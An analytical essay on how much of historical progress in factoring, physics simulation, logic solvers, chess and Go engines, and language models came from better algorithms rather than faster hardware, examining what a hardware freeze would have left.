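Faster machines brought that size within reach. Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that people could barely factor a difficult 20-digit number in 1970. By 1990 the record for his own method was 116 digits. In 1994 volunteers used it to factor a 129-digit number that a *Scientific American* column had estimated would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. More than 600 people donated computing time, equal to about 5,000 years on a machine that carries out a million instructions per second. Two years later a team factored a 130-digit number with the number field sieve, using a fraction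 of that computing. By 2005 the number field sieve had factored a 200-digit number, and Stevenhagen writes that no other algorithm could handle integers of that size.

Discovering the number field sieve took very little hardware. John Pollard proposed it in 1988 and tested it on a small computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, using a number whose factors were already known. A hardware freeze in 1985 would probably not have stopped him. Other researchers could then have extended the method to general numbers, since that was mainly a mathematical task. But they would have had much less reason to use it, because most numbers they could factor would have been below the crossover size, where the method becomes faster than older ones.

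*The Number Field Sieve*, a set of lecture slides, traces factoring with continued fractions to a 1931 paper by Derrick Lehmer and Ralph Powers. It calls the version that Michael Morrison and John Brillhart published 44 years later, in 1975, the first practical algorithm for factoring large numbers. A hardware freeze in 1940 would very likely have prevented the method's adoption, since it involves far too much arithmetic to be attractive by hand.

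Researchers have also kept improving the number field sieve itself. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, factored a 240-digit number with much less computing than people expected from earlier records, by using variants of the algorithm and choosing its settings carefully. They could have done some of that tuning on smaller numbers, but the best settings change with the size of the number.

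Factoring records are a poor way to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. Grace found that the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year since the 1970s, but that the computing time used to set it had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, even after a rough adjustment for faster processors. People were also using more machines for longer. She left open how much of the progress came from hardware.

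### Physics simulation and the choice of examples

Physicists often simulate magnetic materials as a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up or down. A simple program picks one spin at a time and flips it with a probability that depends on its neighbours and the temperature. According to a 2004 report on scientific computing that Grace cites, faster computers sped up such simulations about 1,000-fold between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms contributed another factor of 10 million. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for 70 percent of the combined speedup.

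Much of that gain depends on the size of the grid. Near the temperature at which a material becomes magnetic, neighbouring spins line up in large clusters, and flipping them one at a time changes the overall pattern very slowly. The number of passes needed to get a fresh pattern grows roughly with the square of the grid's width. In the late 1980s physicists found ways to flip whole clusters at once, which removes most of this slowdown. The gain is very roughly 100-fold on a grid 10 spins wide and a million-fold on one 1,000 spins wide. If hardware had been frozen in 1970, physicists would probably still have made this discovery, because it rests on a piece of probability theory, but they would have been stuck with smaller grids and lost much of the benefit.

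The same 2004 report shows software and hardware contributing about equally to simulations of fusion energy. Grace warns that the report was apparently written to encourage funding for such simulations, so its examples were probably chosen to show off progress. She has similar doubts about mixed-integer programming, which attracted attention because it had improved so quickly.

Measured progress in logic solvers can depend heavily on the choice of examples. Grace cites a collection compiled to illustrate rapid progress, which includes a formula that took about 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. That is a 16,000-fold speedup, though the hardware is unclear. Grace also looked at 189 handcrafted and industrial formulas from consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, run on similar hardware. The best times fell by only about 19 percent a year. She thinks her averaging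 method somewhat understates the gain, but by far too little to explain the difference between the two results.

Her summary that algorithmic gains were "fifty to one hundred percent" as large as hardware gains draws on evidence of very uneven quality. The competition results fit it reasonably well, since a 19 percent annual fall in solving time amounts to about 0.3 doublings of speed a year, or roughly 60 percent of the rate of Moore's law.

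## Chess and Go programs

Games make it easy to compare software from different decades, because an old program can play a new one on any computer that runs both. They are also useful for separating the compute a program uses to play from the compute its programmers used to develop it.

### Elo ratings and tree search

An Elo rating measures a player's strength by results against other rated players. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. The expected score is 64 percent for a lead of 100 points and 91 percent for a lead of 400. Garry Kasparov, the world champion in the 1990s, had a rating of about 2,850.

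Most chess programs choose their moves by tree search. The program looks at each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then scores the final positions, for instance by counting pieces, and the program works backwards, assuming that both sides choose their best moves. It can skip many lines that can't affect the choice, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated in 1991 that a program must run about six times faster to look one level deeper.

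Each doubling of speed lets a chess program search about 0.4 of a level deeper, however fast it already is. Grace describes experiments from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. Up to a rating of 2,000, an extra level added about 200 points, or roughly 77 points per doubling of speed, and it added less above that. Once a program is strong, deeper search changes its choice of move less often, and draws become more common. Blass's forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* puts the gain per doubling at about 70 points in the past and almost nothing for the best programs now.

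Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) measured the same decline by playing Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, against slower copies of itself.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 225 |

### Fifty points a year

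Grace found that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware may have accounted for roughly half of this. *Elo versus speed*, another forum post, traces a common estimate of 50 to 70 points per doubling of speed to Levy and Newborn's book. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would contribute 25 to 35 points a year, which is similar to Grace's estimate.

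The data are very noisy, though. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by an average of 120 points. Grace subtracted estimates for the extra cores and the operating system, which left only 0 to 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. Chess programmers usually assumed a doubling was worth 60. A much stronger program also took the lead on the list at the same time.

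Go programs improved by about one stone (a step in the game's handicap system) a year over three decades. By the late 2000s, they mostly chose moves by playing out many partly random games from each position and seeing which moves won most often. Doubling the number of these playouts added about 100 rating points at middle levels of play and less at higher levels, so Grace again attributed around half of the improvement to hardware. Better software could reach the same strength with far fewer playouts. In one 2008 test, MoGo, a leading program, needed 64 playouts to match a weaker program that used 1,024.

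### The 1995 championship on new software or new hardware

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate better software from software that is only better suited to bigger machines. The first of its two matches would measure how little compute a new program needs to beat an old program running on the old program's usual hardware. The second would measure how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. If the ratio of the old program's compute to the new program's is much larger in the second match, much of the progress came from adapting to bigger computers.

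Later that year Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate how much 20 years of progress would have helped a competitor in 1995, when the program Fritz won the world computer championship. A team with modern software could have won with about one-fiftieth of the compute Fritz used, while one with modern hardware could have won spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about 10, so software accounts for at most 36 percent of the combined doublings.

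The ranking reverses if the target is the strength of programs in 2015, because the old software can't reach it on any affordable hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. About 200 times as much compute raised its rating by 274 points, from 2,415 to 2,689. It then drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and won none. Stockfish was still 941 points ahead. If Rebel had kept gaining 36 points per doubling of compute, it would have needed about 70 million times as much to catch up, and its gains would almost certainly have shrunk long before then.

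Better pruning can explain much of this, because the same pruning rule helps far more on a fast machine. Suppose an old program needs six times as much compute for each extra level of depth, and a new one that skips more unpromising moves needs only three times as much. By searching 1,000 positions, the new program reaches a depth that the old one would need 78 times as many positions to reach. With a million positions, the factor is about 6,100.

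Hippke attributes 77 percent of the Elo gain over 25 years to algorithms, but only about half of the gain over ten years. The share rises because each doubling of compute adds fewer points. A reader of the 2021 discussion suggested modeling Elo as log(log(compute)) plus a software term that grows steadily with time, t. If compute grows exponentially, its contribution grows only as log t, so most of the annual gain comes from compute early on and from software later. The formula is a simplification, but it shows how algorithms' share of the gain could rise even if research continued at a constant pace.

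Hippke also compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, and the 2021 version could match the 2013 version with about a thirtieth of the compute. This is close to the result Christiano's test would give if programmers had not specially adapted Stockfish to bigger machines in those years. But both figures come from fast games, and the second is based on only ten games.

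### Compute in play and compute in development

All these comparisons count only the compute used during play. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books, tables of endgame positions and learned rules if producing them had taken more compute than the old program's team could have used. He chose Stockfish 8 for his 1995 estimate because it had no neural network, but programmers had used a lot of compute to test it.

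Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have tested changes with a system called Fishtest. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that a developer submits a proposed change, and volunteers' computers play games between the changed program and the current one. The server compares two hypotheses as the games are played, for example that the change is worth 2 Elo points and that it is worth nothing, and stops the test when the results favour one by about 19 to 1.

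Most of the gains are tiny. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists thresholds of 0 to 2 rating points for Stockfish's short games and 0 to 10 for weak programs. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) gives the results for one adjustment to Stockfish's settings. The adjustment passed its first test after 78,172 games, with 20,207 wins, 19,894 losses and 38,071 draws, a lead of about 1.4 rating points. A second test took another 44,360 games.

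The number of games needed to detect an improvement is inversely proportional to the square of its size. With about half the games drawn, an improvement of 50 Elo points becomes clear after roughly 100 games, but an improvement of 2 points takes about 60,000. By November 2026, volunteers had played more than 10.3 billion games on Fishtest, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

In 2020 Stockfish gained an evaluation function that uses a small neural network, a method Yu Nasu had developed for Japanese chess two years earlier. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Training it takes far more compute. For version 18, Stockfish's developers trained the network on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a separate program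 that runs best on graphics chips. For version 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network.

Stockfish's developers wrote a trainer for graphics chips that could produce a good network in a couple of hours. That figure excludes the compute volunteers had already used to train Leela and generate its data, which Stockfish's developers call essential.

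DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also took a lot of compute to develop and run. DeepMind trained one network to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, using 50 graphics chips for about three weeks. It improved that network through self-play, then trained another to predict the winner from 30 million positions, using 50 chips for another week. The main multi-machine version in DeepMind's paper ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

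AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess without human games by playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. The self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, and another 16 newer chips trained the network. Once trained, AlphaZero used only four chips to play a game. The self-play took about as much chip time as AlphaZero would use in 3,750 games with three hours per side.

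A finished Go program's performance on old hardware can also obscure how much its development depended on newer hardware. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, an open-source Go program, reaches strong amateur level on a single processor core with only one neural network evaluation per move. According to the commenter, older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters of computers. If KataGo were tested on an old machine, the whole gain would count as algorithmic progress, although the commenter attributes most of it to new hardware that made neural networks practical.

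### The dispute over hardware's share

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, argued in late 2021 that hardware had driven most of the progress in AI. He reasoned roughly that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More compute improves results directly and also lets people run more experiments, refine evaluation functions in chess and train neural networks. Hardware's share is even larger if it includes the software gains that depend on hardware. He cited Hippke's chess experiments, among other evidence.

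One reader asked whether the search method of older chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute. The same reader objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, so their work can be important even if their number grows slowly. Another noted that a fixed chess program's Elo grows only logarithmically when compute grows exponentially. Falling compute prices therefore don't by themselves show that hardware was the main cause of progress.

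Another participant tried to reconcile these views by proposing that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps a lot, above which the benefit falls off steeply. New algorithms mainly extend that range. On this view, most of the gain should still count as hardware progress, even though using the hardware required new algorithms. The first reader replied that this works only if researchers find a suitable algorithm soon after the compute becomes available, and doubted that the relation between compute and performance would stay smooth across very different algorithms.

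Both sides could accept every number in Hippke's experiments and still disagree, because they divide the credit differently when a gain needs both a new algorithm and a faster machine.

### A hardware freeze in 1995

Programmers could probably have found many of the main search ideas without faster hardware. One example is null-move pruning, which chess programmers were using by 1995. The program lets its opponent move twice in a row, and if its own position is still very good, it stops searching that line. Another is to search the least promising moves less deeply, which became standard in the 2000s. Each brought a large gain, so about a hundred games could have been enough to show that it worked.

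Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. After recalibrating the speeds, Hippke moved the date to 1997, still about nine years before home programs reached that level. If a 1995 computer was half as fast as one from 1997, Stockfish 8's rating on it would have been about 2,750, or 335 points above Rebel's. Christiano's factor of 50 gives a similar figure, at 60 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 reaches about 3,400 on a 2020 computer, so roughly a third of the total gain would have remained if hardware had stopped improving in 1995. The estimate is rough because the ratings come from different lists and the speeds could be wrong by a factor of a few. Stockfish's programmers also hadn't tried to make it run well on such old machines.

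A hardware freeze would have slowed small adjustments but not ruled out most of them. Four short Fishtest games take about two minutes on one processor core, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, so 60,000 games take about three weeks. Because the games are timed, a 1995 computer would have needed the same three weeks, though it would have searched fewer positions. Volunteer testing began in 2013 largely because someone organised it. The 600 volunteers who helped to factor a large number in 1994 could have finished a 60,000-game test in under an hour, though they would have needed about 35 years to supply all the processor time that Fishtest has used.

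Slower hardware would have hindered learned evaluation much more. If a network needs a billion operations to score one position, a home computer of 1995 might have taken nearly a minute. Scoring 100 billion positions would have taken one such machine more than 100,000 years. Running a finished network would have been much less of a problem. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, though the experiment didn't limit memory to what such machines had. Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the compute.

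The idea of learning from self-play did not need faster hardware. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro trained a small network to play backgammon close to the level of the best humans, mostly by having it play against itself. Researchers stuck with 1995 machines could have kept looking for small networks that helped in chess, but they would have had fewer options in Go. Bernd Brügmann tried random playouts in 1993, but his program was weak even on a small board, and strong programs based on the idea appeared only after 2006.

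## Neural networks: gains that grow with the size of the training run

Researchers can rarely test old neural networks against new ones as chess programmers do, because retraining an old design at modern scale is expensive and the result has little use. Instead, they usually measure how much performance has improved, estimate how much of the improvement extra compute would have produced by itself, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress.

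### Progress as what compute doesn't explain

One way to calculate the remainder is to pick a level of performance and record the least training compute any network needed to reach it each year. OpenAI used this method to get its 44-fold figure for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7-fold a year. Another way is to fit a statistical model in which performance depends on both compute and date, and treat the effect of the date as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used this method on hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a total reduction of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

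Later estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. Epoch AI lists central estimates from 2024 and 2025 that range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error ranges from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One of these studies, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compares models of different sizes from the same family to find out how much compute alone improves results. Its estimate of algorithmic progress is 5-fold a year if it uses the Llama models for that comparison and 4-fold if it uses the Llama 2 models.

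A remainder includes everything that compute doesn't explain, such as better training data, training aimed at the tests, and wrong guesses about how much compute a company used. The statistical models often assume that all labs have equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the rate behind the 22,000-fold figure.

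The most important assumption for the frozen-hardware question is that an algorithmic advance is worth the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption because there isn't enough data to test it. If it is wrong, some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, which the calculation was meant to exclude.

### How a gain can depend on scale

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how poor the predictions are. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is never fully predictable, so researchers look at how far the loss is above this floor. This excess loss usually falls as a power of training compute, so it halves each time compute grows by a fixed factor.

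Suppose an old design's excess loss halves with every 10,000-fold increase in compute, and a new design's halves with every 1,000-fold increase. Both have an excess loss of 4 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, the crossover size.

| Excess loss | Compute for old design | Compute for new design | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| 1 | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 100 |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes such gains with a function, f(C), where the new design needs C / f(C) of compute to perform as well as the old design does with C. In this example, f(C) = (C / 10¹⁵)^(1/4). f(10¹⁹) is 10, so the new design needs only 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the old one at 10¹⁹, and f(10²³) is 100. Below 10¹⁵ FLOP, f(C) is less than 1 and the old design is better. For a scale-invariant advance, f(C) would be constant.

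Suppose everyone switches to the new design when training runs reach 10¹⁸ FLOP, then changes nothing for five years while compute grows 4-fold a year. Runs reach about 10²¹ FLOP. Measured against the old design, the gain rises from 10-fold to 100-fold, or about 58 percent a year. Measured against the new design, there is no algorithmic progress. Both calculations are correct, so a rate of progress means little unless we know which model is the baseline.

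### Experiments on small language models

The biggest design change in language models began in 2017, when the Transformer started to replace the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory as it goes. A Transformer uses attention, which compares each token directly with those before it, and can process all the tokens in a passage at once during training.

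*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, begins with the smaller changes that followed. In tests called ablations, the researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before the attention step instead of after it. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of marking each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. The other changes each gave less than a 1.2-fold gain.

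Multiplying these gains together exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times expected from testing each one separately. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain that multiplication would suggest. Adding generous estimates from other research for changes they didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

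To see whether scale could explain the shortfall, they trained each design at many sizes. Excess loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, C^(−0.089) for one with older components, and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

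The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between the size of the model and the amount of text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much compute make its model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from switching to the second rule is almost zero at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

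### From 8-fold to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. An earlier version of the paper gave 91 percent, and the estimates of 21,400-fold and 155-fold that Forethought cites also come from an earlier version. The new total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small improvements might explain the difference, or the extrapolation might be wrong.

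At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same set of changes yields only about a 20-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would provide in ten years. The usual claim that algorithms have outpaced hardware in AI therefore holds only for large training runs.

The choice of starting point matters as much here as in the invented example. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For a series of increasingly large models of this kind, the efficiency gain appears to grow by about 63 percent a year if the starting point is an LSTM, but stays at 2-fold if it is an ordinary Transformer.

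The experiments were very small, though. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Over that range, a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

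The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and did little comparable work on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues chose the learning rate for each design carefully, but better settings might still narrow the gap. They note that people long thought a simple optimiser was much worse than its rival for training Transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the difference.

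Other evidence suggests that they understate the effect of scale. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2-fold, but Forethought cites two studies that both found it grows with compute. The studies disagree a good deal about the size of the gain. One puts it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰.

I trust the direction of the result much more than the number 352. The Transformer's advantage clearly grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a growing advantage would explain why ablations show so much less progress than historical comparisons do. But nobody has shown that the advantage kept growing at the same rate for another four or five factors of ten.

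### A test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scales, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, multi-query attention and sparse attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which matters most for long texts. They classed layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, which organises attention to suit a graphics chip's memory, as compute-independent. The largest gains came from the compute-dependent advances. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, and the gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding at about 1.7-fold each.

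They then tested five of these methods on nanoGPT, a simple program for training language models, at two sizes.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

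A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model but hardly at all in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification.

Results at two sizes, one only about twice the other, can't show much, because any two different results will form a trend, and it may not continue. Neither compute-dependent method reached a gain above 1, so their benefit at large scale remains a prediction. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half as size increased. If we take the figures at face value, these methods depend on scale too, but in the opposite direction.

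The figures for the larger model also conflict. Sanderson and colleagues define the gain by how soon a method reaches the final loss of the unmodified model. They report that both compute-dependent methods reached a lower best loss than the unmodified model, so both gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention had already become helpful at 110 million parameters, and the evidence for scale-dependence is stronger than they claim. They also stopped training after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs. They didn't test the Transformer against an older design or train a mixture-of-experts model, so their classification of the most valuable advances relies on other people's results.

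### Comparing 809 released models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked at finished models instead. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods (the "secret sauce") and the particular model.

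Shared progress increased what developers got from their compute 7.5-fold between the first part of the period and the last, or a little over 3-fold a year. The estimates show all of that gain by the middle of the period and none afterward. Differences between developers were larger, and the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as a typical small one. Even models from the same company varied widely in efficiency.

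At the frontier, compute mattered far more. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in the first part. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of such frontier models to compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside estimate. Leaving out the models with outside estimates didn't change the general pattern.

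Among small models, better methods mattered more. The smallest later model to pass a modest score needed one-fiftieth of the compute used by the first model from a major developer to pass it. But some of that saving may depend on large models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, and Epoch AI notes that the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the bigger one. A laboratory with frozen hardware could distil only from models it could train.

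These results are an attribution, with the same weakness as Grötschel's. The method also assumes that extra compute improves every model at the same rate, whatever its design. If a new design makes compute more productive, the method will attribute part of that benefit to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the effect of compute changed over time and found no significant difference. But nearly all of their models were probably Transformers, so the check is weak evidence about a change as large as the one from LSTMs to Transformers.

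### Better data

Much of the remainder may come from changes in training data rather than from algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Qwen3 does much better on tests of those subjects. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure web text, such as forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on that.

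In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better training text with the gains from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Measured in doublings of compute, data provided about two thirds of the combined gain.

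The two gains overlap, though. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but the newest recipe with the newest text was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair. That is a gain of 1.57-fold a year, well below most historical estimates. Patel and Han suggest that their runs were too small to show scale-dependent gains, and that different data would do better on different tests. They also think the main value of better recipes was making large runs possible, since training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. An improvement that prevents these failures may not save any compute on a small run.

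This result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. They trained every model on the same collection of text and measured loss on it, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Patel and Han's experiments could not detect gains from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, because their oldest recipe was already a Transformer.

Nanochat provides a rougher check. In 2026 this small program matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for about $73 of computing instead of $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips and 8 from better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* credits algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss over the same years. The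 two figures use different measures, but the contrast shows that estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on what people count as an algorithm.

How much training data would have improved during a hardware freeze depends on where the data came from. People can write good examples and choose good sources without faster chips. Filtering might even help more during a freeze, because small models have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites research finding that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Text written by large models depends more on faster hardware, because someone has to train those models first.

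### What scale-dependence leaves open

If hardware had stopped improving in 2017 but researchers had still found the same methods, much of the algorithmic gain would have remained. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Another 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models brings the total to about 154-fold, or 7.3 of the 11.7 doublings in their reconstruction for 2023. If training runs had never grown beyond 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain would have been 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. Both cases assume that the freeze would not have affected discovery, so the gains are smaller only because the same methods help less at lower compute.

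A method that pays off mainly at large scale may still come from small experiments, as multi-query attention did. Sanderson and colleagues say this may often happen, and the Transformer is a good example. Its inventors trained the basic version with about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times less than the 2023 level, and it beat models that had used more than 20 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found a nearly 8-fold advantage with far smaller runs. An advantage that large is much easier to notice than the gains of a few percent that chess programmers work on.

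Chinchilla's rule is a harder case. It makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so researchers with small machines would have had little reason to look for it. Later work traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up period for every run. Researchers could have corrected those last two errors on small models.

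Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could hide other scale-dependent methods, including some that do worse than existing ones in small experiments. Forethought adds that more compute makes such methods easier to recognise, since even a clumsy version of the Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. Under a strict freeze, though, failing to discover a method that helps only above the largest possible training run would cause no further loss, because nobody could have used it. The further loss would come from methods that would have helped on the existing machines but that researchers could find only through more or larger experiments than those machines allowed.

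## The computing power needed to discover AI methods

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California tried to measure how much compute researchers use to develop a new AI method. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they appeared. All 36 innovations concern pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They include the Transformer, rotary encoding and Chinchilla's rule, along with less famous work such as removing duplicate lines from web text and spreading a training run over many chips.

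### Thirty-six innovations

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The Transformer paper's experiments, including its ablations, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett also recorded the hardware's peak speed. The Transformer paper used eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together could perform about 85 trillion operations per second. Some researchers supplied their figures privately, and some papers gave too little information for an estimate.

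Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers can check it with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. But those few steps may require many chips. One method of dividing a model among chips required hardware with the peak speed of about 480 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chips in 2023.

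For the other 27, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Chip speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation. They may not have needed to. Barnett thinks the number of operations grew at least partly because larger machines were available.

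Barnett then counted how many innovations a cap on compute would have excluded. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have excluded about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trends continue, though, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and, leaving out the negligible cases, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels, which are 10 to 100 times lower than what the largest training runs of 2025 used, might slow progress.

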